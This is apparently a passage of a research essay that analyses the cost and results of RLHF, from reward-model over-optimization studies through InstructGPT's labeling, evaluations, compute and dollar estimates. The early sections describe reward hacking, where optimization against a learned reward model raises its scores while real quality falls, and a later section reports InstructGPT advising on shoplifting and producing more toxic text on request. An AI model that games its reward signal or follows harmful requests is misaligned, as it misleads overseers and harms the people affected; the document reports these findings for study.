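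Even with these reservations, using a larger pretrained model is a good way to save on labels. Pretraining one costs far more than hiring labelers for a few thousand hours, but a developer pays for it once and can use the model for many tasks. A company that builds the larger model anyway gets a better reward model for little more than the cost of running it.

### Optimizing too hard

Stiennon and colleagues tested for over-optimization by training a series of models against the same reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization the labelers' ratings fell while the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising.

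OpenAI published an over-optimized summary from the far end of the series. A 28-year-old man had asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane demand for a change of policy.

The reward models had more ordinary flaws that training could exploit. They undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people ask for advice. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to the end of the human summary raised the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model's score about two-thirds of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, so increasing the model's size partly made up for gaps in the labels.

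ROUGE, a standard automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the learned reward model.

Measuring the effect in detail would have taken far more human labels than anyone wanted to buy. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized against those, and checked the results with the original. When they optimized by best-of-n, with the smaller reward model choosing the answer, the true gain followed the formula

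$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as d grows. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and falls to zero when d is 4. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with a logarithm of d in place of the second d.

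Larger reward models and more labels both raised the peak, but a stronger KL penalty did not. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also compared writing models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Once a developer reaches the peak, using more computation to optimize against the same reward model makes the product worse, and further progress requires new labels or a better reward model.

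Some newer methods save money by training on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model, but overoptimization remains a problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

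Buying more labels helps less and less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is the smaller term, there is room to optimize further. If log M is smaller, extra optimization achieves nothing and may do harm. On the simplest reading of the formula, going from 60,000 comparisons to 600,000 would increase the gain by only about 10%, even with the best choice of K.

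The law closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, but the judgments came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than people. The proof also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the data. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, in large part because of pretraining. The 2020 models, for example, generalized from Reddit posts to news.

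## InstructGPT: what the labelers compared and preferred

The 2020 models only summarized text. OpenAI's paying customers sent GPT-3 requests for everything from advertisements to lists of baby names, and for InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same method to all of these requests. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in the same way, which let them compare a small tuned model with a large untuned one.

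### Customers' prompts and forty contractors

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. The team took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and took test prompts only from customers whose prompts weren't used in training. The test set had 3,196 prompts, half of them under 50 tokens long. In a similar set that contractors sorted by type, 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas.

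About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and judged the finished models. The team hired them through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. To judge the models, a contractor read several answers to a prompt and graded each from 1 to 7. The contractor then answered yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it contained made-up facts, and ranked the answers from best to worst. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons.

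The contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted, and they marked the intent as unclear in 8% of the test prompts. Their preferences therefore show how well an answer fit their own reading of the request. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports that Leike said at the launch that customers in the beta test also much preferred InstructGPT, though he gave no figure.

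### The 1.3-billion-parameter result

Ouyang and colleagues compared most models with the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, because its performance was near the middle of the range. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to this baseline in 73.4% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2 points. Ouyang and colleagues plotted the win rate of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT but didn't state the number. It was higher than the win rate of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and they report that it remained higher when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

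The best-known claim about InstructGPT is therefore an inference from two separate sets of comparisons. Other models in the study allow a check on this kind of inference. A version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN, a public collection of instructions, won 29.8% of its comparisons with the common opponent, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When labelers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78%. For a model tuned on T0, another public collection, the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. In both cases, the indirect method predicted the right winner but overestimated InstructGPT's win rate by about nine percentage points.

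Training the small model also required larger ones. Every InstructGPT model was trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and PPO used another network of that size to estimate how much reward to expect. Neither is needed after training, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model still takes little compute to run. But a developer with nothing larger than a 1.3-billion-parameter pretrained model could not have used this method.

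Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how many times more pretraining computation an untuned model would need to perform as well as InstructGPT. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so pretraining computation is proportional to the number of parameters, and the 175-billion-parameter model used about 135 times as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter one. They put InstructGPT's gain at over 130 times on some standard language tests and over 3,900 times for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests.

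The labelers' comparison alone supports a factor of 135 at most, so the figure of 3,900 must rest on extrapolation to models larger than GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues say they are not highly confident in any single estimate. One would also expect a very large multiple for a skill that models hardly learn in pretraining.

### How far a prompt or demonstrations would go

Untuned GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it often failed to attempt the task. The team also compared the largest InstructGPT with better GPT-3 versions of the same size.

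| Opponent, 175 billion parameters | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labelers' demonstrations | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

To create the few-shot prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team kept the version that scored highest with the reward model. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prompt 71% of the time. Two hours of work therefore reduced InstructGPT's lead over an even split by about two-fifths, without any training. Later experiments took prompting much further.

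By the same measure, training on demonstrations (SFT) closed about a third of the gap, slightly less than the prompt did. But both fractions are rough, their margins of error overlap, and labelers preferred the SFT model when they compared it with prompted GPT-3.

The 73.4% win rate over the SFT model shows a large gain from RLHF in the narrow sense, meaning the reward model and reinforcement learning. This step also took more human work, since labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts in addition to the roughly 13,000 demonstrations. As with the 2020 summaries, nobody tested what labelers would have achieved by spending the same hours writing more demonstrations. PPO-ptx, the variant that mixes in pretraining text, made little difference to labelers' preferences.

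The steps come out differently on narrower measures. OpenAI published these results for GPT-3, the SFT models and InstructGPT, with the model sizes combined:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up facts when it should have used only the text supplied | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 22% | 21% | 41% |

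Training on demonstrations produced most of the improvement in suitability. It also reduced made-up facts by more than the full process did, because the reinforcement step then roughly doubled their rate. (Ouyang and colleagues give 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17%, which would make the increase larger.) One possible reason is that the demonstrations were short. For the prompts that contractors wrote themselves, half of the demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter, and a model that imitates very short answers has less room to invent facts. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the whole gain came from the reinforcement step.

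The models tuned on FLAN and T0 show how much the choice of examples mattered. Both collections turn existing language datasets into instructions with answers. The team trained GPT-3 on about 900,000 examples from each, roughly seventy times the number of demonstrations used to train the SFT model. Labelers rated the resulting models' outputs about as highly as those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and below those of the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favor tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

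This is a reason for caution about how cheap the tuning was. OpenAI's demonstrations did better with far fewer examples largely because they resembled the test requests, and OpenAI knew what customers requested because it already had a product. Even so, it had to ask contractors to invent prompts for the first version, since customers rarely wrote plain instructions to a model that didn't follow them.

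The tuned models also followed some kinds of instruction that the labelers had hardly covered. At least 96% of the data was in English, yet the largest InstructGPT could answer in other languages and explain computer code. The evidence is a few examples with prompts the researchers picked. In one, the model received a request in Swedish for a story about a frog and wrote most of it in English.

### Was the comparison fair to GPT-3?

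The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Customers had written them for early versions of InstructGPT, so they tended to be direct instructions. People who used GPT-3 had learned to typically write prompts like "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3.", which a text predictor would likely continue with another name.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than before. This is the most important check in the study, because it rules out the wrong kind of prompt as the only reason GPT-3 lost.

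Another worry is that the models had learned the tastes of the 40 people who then judged them. The team hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The new contractors came from the same two companies as the original labelers, so the result extends to other people in the same line of work but is little evidence of what the public would prefer.

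Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the new contractors did so 77% of the time. If the disagreement is random, it makes the better model's win rate look smaller. If the labelers shared a preference and each departed from it at random, 73% agreement would mean that each judgment matched the shared preference about 84% of the time. A model that was better on every prompt would then win only 84% of comparisons, which is about what InstructGPT achieved against GPT-3 (85%). The calculation is crude, since people surely agree more often when one answer ignores the question. The disagreement casts more doubt on whether the labelers had one preference to learn than on the win rate.

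The effect of length is harder to rule out. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to mark down overly long or rambling answers, but they report no correction for length like the one in the 2020 study. The lack of a correction matters more for the comparison with the SFT model, which was trained on short demonstrations, than for the comparison with GPT-3, whose answers were often long and irrelevant.

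### Usefulness and safety

The most serious objection to reading these results as a fall in the cost of alignment is that the labelers mainly rewarded usefulness, which their instructions put first during training. In an example the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT advised on which parts of the store to choose and how to hide the goods. GPT-3 was safer only because it failed at the task and returned a list of unrelated questions.

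The toxicity tests show the same obedience in numbers. The team gave the models 5,000 sentence openings, many of them offensive, and used an automatic rater called Perspective to score how toxic the continuations were. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where lower is better:

| Instruction given with the opening | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
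| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The instruction to be respectful had little effect on GPT-3, while both instructions strongly affected InstructGPT. Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Human raters found the same pattern for the respectful instruction and for no instruction. The toxicity figures in OpenAI's announcement match the middle row, where the models were told to be respectful, but OpenAI did not mention that instruction in the announcement.

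Following instructions can make a model safer. A company that builds a product on InstructGPT can put a request for respectful language before every prompt and expect it to work, which it could not do with GPT-3. But the company's customers can type instructions too, and the training did not teach the model to prioritize the company's instructions over theirs.

InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in bias. The researchers measured how evenly each model divided its probability between two sentences that differ only in the person described, such as a mechanic who is "he" in one and "she" in the other. An even split scores 1, and a split of 80 to 20 scores 0.72. On the pairs about gender, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When the prompt included the request for respect, GPT-3's score rose to 0.796 and InstructGPT's fell to 0.696. The score measures how strongly a model favors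 one sentence, not which one it favors, so a model that strongly preferred the female mechanic would also count as biased.

TruthfulQA contains questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to human raters, the tuned models gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. The claim that a small aligned model beats a large unaligned one is based on this 1.3-billion-parameter model.

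InstructGPT could also answer nonsensical questions as if their premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before noting that no hard evidence supports them. The researchers attributed this to the small number of training prompts with false premises. They also suspected that the model hedged on simple questions because they had told labelers to reward humility.

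One reply to the charge that Ouyang and colleagues measured only usefulness is that they changed the labelers' priorities for the final evaluation. They told labelers that for most tasks "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful". Labelers were to prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer only if it was much more helpful and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. The win rates therefore come from people who were told to penalize untruthful and harmful answers.

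This reply works better for truthfulness than for harmlessness. Labelers could apply the rule about harm only when an answer was harmful, and few customer prompts led to harmful answers. Contractors flagged about 7% of the prompts for the reward model as sensitive. OpenAI reported that sexual, violent or abusive content was equally rare in GPT-3's and InstructGPT's answers to customers. Earlier in the project, labelers also marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but the team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. An 85% win rate on customer prompts is therefore very weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone tries to do damage with it.

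Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the models to a particular group, made up of the labelers, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. The customers came from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences for everyone.

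That description is fair, and it limits what others can infer from the experiment. The study shows that tuning made the model much better at doing what users ask, at low cost. When a user's request conflicts with what the developer would want, the tuned model could be worse than the one it replaced. OpenAI left the work of teaching it to refuse such requests for later versions.

### What the models lost on standard tests

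The models got better at following instructions but worse at some other tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard tests, with and without worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD and DROP test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions need some arithmetic. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
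|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

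Ordinary PPO lowered translation scores by about a third. With examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx regained about three-quarters of what PPO had lost on DROP and translation and all of what it had lost on SQuAD, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores.

DROP without examples is the exception, since PPO-ptx recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. The model may not have become that much worse at reading, because the test scores an answer by the words it shares with a short reference answer, and a model that phrases its answers differently loses points. The SFT model also fell to 15.8 without examples, but it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3, when given examples that showed the expected form. If the problem is mostly the form of the answers, a user can fix it with a few examples,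 though this makes the prompt longer.

PPO-ptx worked less well for the small model. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with PPO-ptx, scored 45.5 on SQuAD with no examples in the prompt, compared with 45.4 after ordinary PPO and 52.0 before any tuning. PPO-ptx also recovered none of the loss on DROP.

The repair also seems to have erased the small model's gain in truthfulness. By automatic scoring, the untuned model answered 31% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 55% after ordinary PPO and 30% after PPO-ptx. Two of the test's creators had warned the team that automatic scoring exaggerated the gains from PPO, so the true drop was probably smaller. Ouyang and colleagues note that training on pretraining text that contains undesirable behavior can make that behavior more likely, and suggest filtering the text first.

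## InstructGPT: labeling, compute, staff and time

OpenAI reported the compute used for InstructGPT in some detail and gave a round number for the labelers' hours. It published no prices, so a total in dollars depends on assumptions about wages, salaries and hardware.

### Computation

Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9, and training the InstructGPT model of the same size with PPO-ptx took 60. Together, the two training runs took 64.9, or 1.8% of GPT-3's pretraining computation, which is consistent with OpenAI's later figure of less than 2%.

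Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days used for PPO-ptx probably went on preserving abilities that GPT-3 already had. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, counts six operations per parameter for every training token, two to run the token through the network and four to work out the adjustments. For PPO-ptx, OpenAI trained on 256,000 of the model's own answers and on eight times as many passages of pretraining text. If each passage filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, the passages came to 4.1 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 300 billion used to pretrain GPT-3. Training on the passages alone would then take about 50 petaflop/s-days.

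The other 10 petaflop/s-days are about what the reinforcement learning itself should need. Writing an answer takes two operations per parameter per token, checking it against the SFT model takes two more, and training on it takes six. If every context window is full, 256,000 answers at ten operations per parameter per token come to 10.4 petaflop/s-days. The same assumption also gives OpenAI's figure of 4.9 for the SFT model, which was trained for 16 passes over 12,725 examples. The real examples averaged fewer than 500 tokens, so OpenAI's numbers may include a lot of padding.

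Without the pretraining text, the tuning would have taken about 15 petaflop/s-days, or 0.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. Labelers liked the plain PPO models, which were tuned without that text, about as much as the models tuned with it. OpenAI therefore used roughly three-quarters of the tuning compute to reduce the losses on standard tests. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher development tax to get a lower performance tax.

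Using a small reward model also saved computation. Using 175 billion parameters for both the reward model and the network that estimates expected reward would have roughly doubled the computation in the reinforcement learning step. Ouyang and colleagues also found that 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably, and that in early experiments 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally good PPO models.

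The 64.9 petaflop/s-days cover only the finished models. The team also tried five learning rates for the largest SFT model, which would take about 25 petaflop/s-days if each run was as long as the final one. The FLAN and T0 comparison models took four more training runs, at around 22 petaflop/s-days each if OpenAI counted them the same way. Adding the plain PPO model brings the total to about 180 petaflop/s-days, or 5% of GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and computation, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what GPT-3 cost, but they don't give the fraction.

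### 20,000 hours of labeling

The labeled training data consisted of 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 prompts with ranked answers. Labelers did another 1,653 demonstrations and 17,887 rankings for validation, held back to check the models during development. The reinforcement step used a third set of 31,144 customer prompts, which needed no labels.

These counts overstate the amount of human work in some cases and understate it in others. The number of demonstrations overstates it because, early in the project, labelers wrote an instruction with several examples of how to follow it, and the researchers made multiple training items from each instruction by sampling different sets of its examples.

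Labelers did more work than the number of ranked prompts suggests, because they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The training set therefore held somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the team dropped ties. But the pairs from one ranking overlap, since a labeler who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking gives about as much information as 18 or 19 independent either-or choices, around half of what 36 would supply. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by keeping each prompt's pairs together, which also meant running each answer through the network only once.

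In August 2022 OpenAI put the total at about 20,000 hours of human feedback. That is 500 hours for each of 40 contractors, or twelve and a half full-time weeks. It is also about 18 minutes per prompt across all the demonstrations and rankings. The true average per prompt was probably lower, because the hours may also include training the labelers, judging the finished models and any work done after the paper came out in March. Even so, ranking was slow, partly because the labeling form had up to eleven yes-or-no questions about each answer.

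OpenAI did not disclose what it paid the labelers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and the other two were neutral. At an assumed rate of $15 to $25 an hour, 20,000 hours of labeling would cost $300,000 to $500,000. For comparison, Brown and colleagues had earlier paid Americans $12 for a task they expected to take an hour, in a study of whether people could recognize articles written by GPT-3. At that rate, the labeling would have cost $240,000. Fees to Upwork and Scale AI would be extra.

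### From 1.8% to Leike's 5–20%

The best available estimate of GPT-3's cost comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It puts the hardware at $4 million over the model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts. This cost is amortized, so it counts only the value the machines lost while OpenAI was using them. Across the four models the paper studied in this way, hardware made up 47–64% of the total cost and research staff most of the rest. If GPT-3 fell within that range, it cost between $6.3 million and $8.5 million.

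The same method gives a rough estimate of what InstructGPT's researchers cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor to a model spent 20% of their working time on it and cost $330,000 a year. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors. If each spent 20% of their time on the project for nine months, they worked three person-years in total.

| Item | Quantity | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
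| Computation | 1.8% of GPT-3's | $72,000 |
| Labelers | 20,000 hours at $15–25 | $300,000–500,000 |
| Researchers | 3 person-years at $330,000 | $990,000 |
| Total | | $1.4–1.6 million |

The first line assumes that experiments increased InstructGPT's computation by the same proportion as GPT-3's. The figure could be too low, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently, but it would have to be several times too low to change the total much, since people account for about 95% of it.

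The 1.8% figure for computation leaves out the labelers and researchers, who cost far more than the computers. This omission explains most of the difference between that figure and Leike's rough guess of 5–20% for the whole development. On the estimates above, InstructGPT cost 16–25% as much as GPT-3, near or just above the top of his range.

The comparison depends on the cost assumed for GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud rental prices give hardware costs about twice as high as their own method does. They think rental prices usually overstate what large developers pay. But if OpenAI paid that much, GPT-3 cost $10–12 million and InstructGPT's share falls to 11–16%, well inside Leike's range.

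Researchers' time is the least certain item. If the nine primary authors had worked on nothing else for nine months, their time alone would have cost $2.2 million. Cottier and colleagues also warn that their salary figures may be unreliable for OpenAI's early years, when its equity was hard to value. Leike helped lead the team and could see the real costs, so his guess deserves more weight than this reconstruction. Still, the low end of his range seems unlikely, because 5% of $6.3–8.5 million is $310,000–430,000, and labeling alone could have cost that much.

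### The small model and the 2% belong to different purchases

OpenAI reported the preference result and the 2% figure in a single sentence, but the preference result is for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the 2% figure is for the 175-billion-parameter one.

OpenAI did not publish the compute used to tune the small model, but it can be estimated with the help of the GPT-3 paper, which lists 27.5 petaflop/s-days for pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3. If tuning compute scaled with the number of parameters, tuning would have taken about 0.5 petaflop/s-days. However, the reward model and the network that estimated expected reward still had 6 billion parameters each. Running both and training the second adds about 0.4, and training the reward model beforehand adds at most 0.3.

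| | 175-billion-parameter model | 1.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (petaflop/s-days) | 3,640 | 27.5 |
| Tuning (petaflop/s-days) | 65 | about 1 (estimate) |
| Tuning as a share of its own pretraining | 1.8% | about 4% |
| Tuning as a share of GPT-3's pretraining | 1.8% | about 0.03% |

The claim about compute is therefore even stronger when the small model is compared with GPT-3. A developer starting from scratch would also have to pretrain a base for the reward model, and Brown and colleagues list 139 petaflop/s-days for the nearest size. Pretraining both the small model and the reward model's base, then doing all the tuning, would take about 168 petaflop/s-days, or 4.6% of the compute used for GPT-3.

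Leike argues that most of the development cost does not depend on a model's size. If so, aligning the 1.3-billion-parameter model alone would have cost more than forty times as much as pretraining it. Pretraining cost about $30,000 at the price of GPT-3's hardware, while labelers and researchers would have cost $1.3–1.5 million whether OpenAI tuned one size or all three.

Tuning would cost less relative to pretraining for a larger model if the team and the number of labels stayed the same. For a model that needs ten times GPT-3's computation, pretraining hardware would cost $40 million and tuning about $2 million, or 5% as much. For GPT-3, tuning cost more than a third as much as the hardware. Leike thinks that in practice developers will spend more on aligning larger models, because a more expensive model justifies a larger team.

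### Nine months, then three

Much of the nine months that Leike reports for GPT-3 would have been hard to save by hiring more people, because the steps had to be done in order. For example, labelers could not rank the SFT model's answers until the team had trained the model. Each step also usually needed some debugging and repetition.

The later drop to three months is the clearest fall in cost over time in the InstructGPT project, because the same organization did similar work at both dates. If the cost of researchers fell in proportion, it would have gone from about $1 million to $330,000. But a competitor with no code or data to reuse would still have faced roughly the original cost.

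The first nine months may have cost OpenAI little in lost sales, because it was selling access to GPT-3 while it worked on InstructGPT. Leike counts a delay as a tax because customers might have paid for the unaligned model in the meantime. OpenAI also offered early versions of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations, and users of these supplied the prompts for later versions. A company that felt unable to release its model until the tuning was finished would have borne the full cost of the delay.

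### More expensive than in 2017

Christiano and colleagues needed about 5 hours of human time for an Atari game, and InstructGPT took 4,000 times as much. Labels and computation for one game cost them $61, excluding the cost of researchers. The same two items cost $370,000–570,000 for InstructGPT, or six to nine thousand times as much.

In absolute terms, the resources needed to align a model with human feedback rose enormously. They fell only relative to pretraining, which the Atari agents didn't have, and to the range of behavior that the feedback covered. At 5 hours per behavior, 20,000 hours would have been enough to train 4,000 Atari-style agents, each capable of only one behavior. InstructGPT was a single model that handled requests from customers whose prompts it had never seen.

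The 2020 summarization project is a closer comparison. It took at least 2,000 labeler hours for a single kind of text. About 4% of the prompts that OpenAI's contractors sorted by type asked for a summary, and 4% of 20,000 hours is about 800. By this rough estimate, the hours spent on summaries fell by more than half. The estimate doesn't show that the summaries were as good, or account for what the researchers had already learned about managing labelers.

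Labels also became more expensive relative to computing. In 2017 the two cost about the same, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. For InstructGPT, labels cost four to seven times as much as computing. A method that needed a tenth of the labels would have cut the combined cost by about three-quarters, so by 2022 it was again worth looking for ways to use less human feedback.

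### Costs paid elsewhere

These totals exclude earlier research. The InstructGPT team reused the reward-model training, reinforcement learning setup and way of working with contractors from the 2020 summarization project. The team included Christiano, Leike and several others who had built the earlier systems.

OpenAI also had the pretrained models, which it would have needed anyway to sell GPT-3. So it is reasonable to exclude their cost when estimating what alignment added, but less so when estimating the full cost of a capable, aligned model. On the estimates above, tuning accounts for about a fifth or less of the combined cost of pretraining and tuning.

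Customers supplied up to 59,000 of the training prompts without payment, after OpenAI told them it might use their data. The totals leave out what OpenAI spent building the product that attracted these customers.

OpenAI reported in August 2022 that some customers found InstructGPT's writing significantly less creative than the pretrained models' writing, and that it had not noticed this from standard tests. This loss is hard to price, but it belongs with the performance taxes. Cottier and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3 is incomplete because it excludes data-center buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

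### Was alignment a better buy than scale?

Ouyang and colleagues' main evidence that alignment was the better investment, at least for their customers' tasks, was that tuning improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

For OpenAI in 2022 this was almost certainly right. It already had GPT-3 and could spend its next $1.5 million on either tuning or pretraining. That sum is about 40% of what GPT-3's hardware cost over its whole development, so it would have bought a modestly larger model. A hundredfold increase in model size had not been enough, and nothing in these experiments suggests that another 40%, or even a doubling, would have been. This conclusion holds even if the estimated prices are wrong by a large margin.

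A developer with neither model would have had a closer choice. GPT-3 takes 22 times as much computation to build as the small tuned model, but only about 2.5 times as much money. The small model costs $1.5–1.7 million including labelers and researchers, compared with $4 million for GPT-3's hardware, assuming both need the same pretraining staff. The small model's advantage grows considerably with use, because each token from its 1.3 billion parameters takes less than a hundredth of the computation.

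GPT-3 was also a poor example of what scale could achieve. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) estimated how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and the amount of training text. By its estimates, a 175-billion-parameter model should train on at least 4.3 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as GPT-3 did. Interpolating between the model sizes it lists suggests that GPT-3's computation would have been better used to train a model with roughly 30 to 45 billion parameters on much more text.

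The small model, by contrast, had more than enough training data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 20 to 27 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion. The small model was therefore very good for its size and the large one weak, so the hundredfold difference in parameters overstates what tuning achieved. The result would probably still hold against a better-trained large model, since a better text predictor would still tend to continue a list of requests instead of answering one.

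The few-shot prompt took two hours of work and was cheaper than either tuning the model or making it larger. A prompt adds tokens to every request, so a busy service would keep paying for it, but someone with only a few requests could reasonably have used the prompt alone.

The conclusion also applies to a time when hardly anyone had spent money on tuning. OpenAI said the results showed "a lot of low-hanging fruit", which suggests it expected later gains to cost more. One experiment gave some early evidence of this. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its reading-comprehension scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

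The restriction to customers' tasks matters most. More than half of the prompts asked for writing or ideas, where a model that understands the request has a large advantage over one that doesn't. On standard tests, scale was much the better buy. These are the scores when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
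| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 36.0 | 39.4 | 45.4 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

Tuning closed about a third of the gap on QuAC and a quarter on Winograd, made almost no difference on HellaSwag or SQuAD, and lowered scores on DROP and translation. Untuned GPT-3, given a few sample translations in the prompt, was better than the tuned model at translating French into English.

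## Experiments that varied model size or cut human data

OpenAI said that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, which would make pretraining the main reason alignment was cheap. On this view, 20,000 hours of labeling were enough because GPT-3 could already write stories and answer questions, and only had to learn when to do so. If so, feedback should help larger pretrained models more, and developers should need much less human data than OpenAI used. Researchers have tested both predictions.

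### Seven model sizes, one set of feedback

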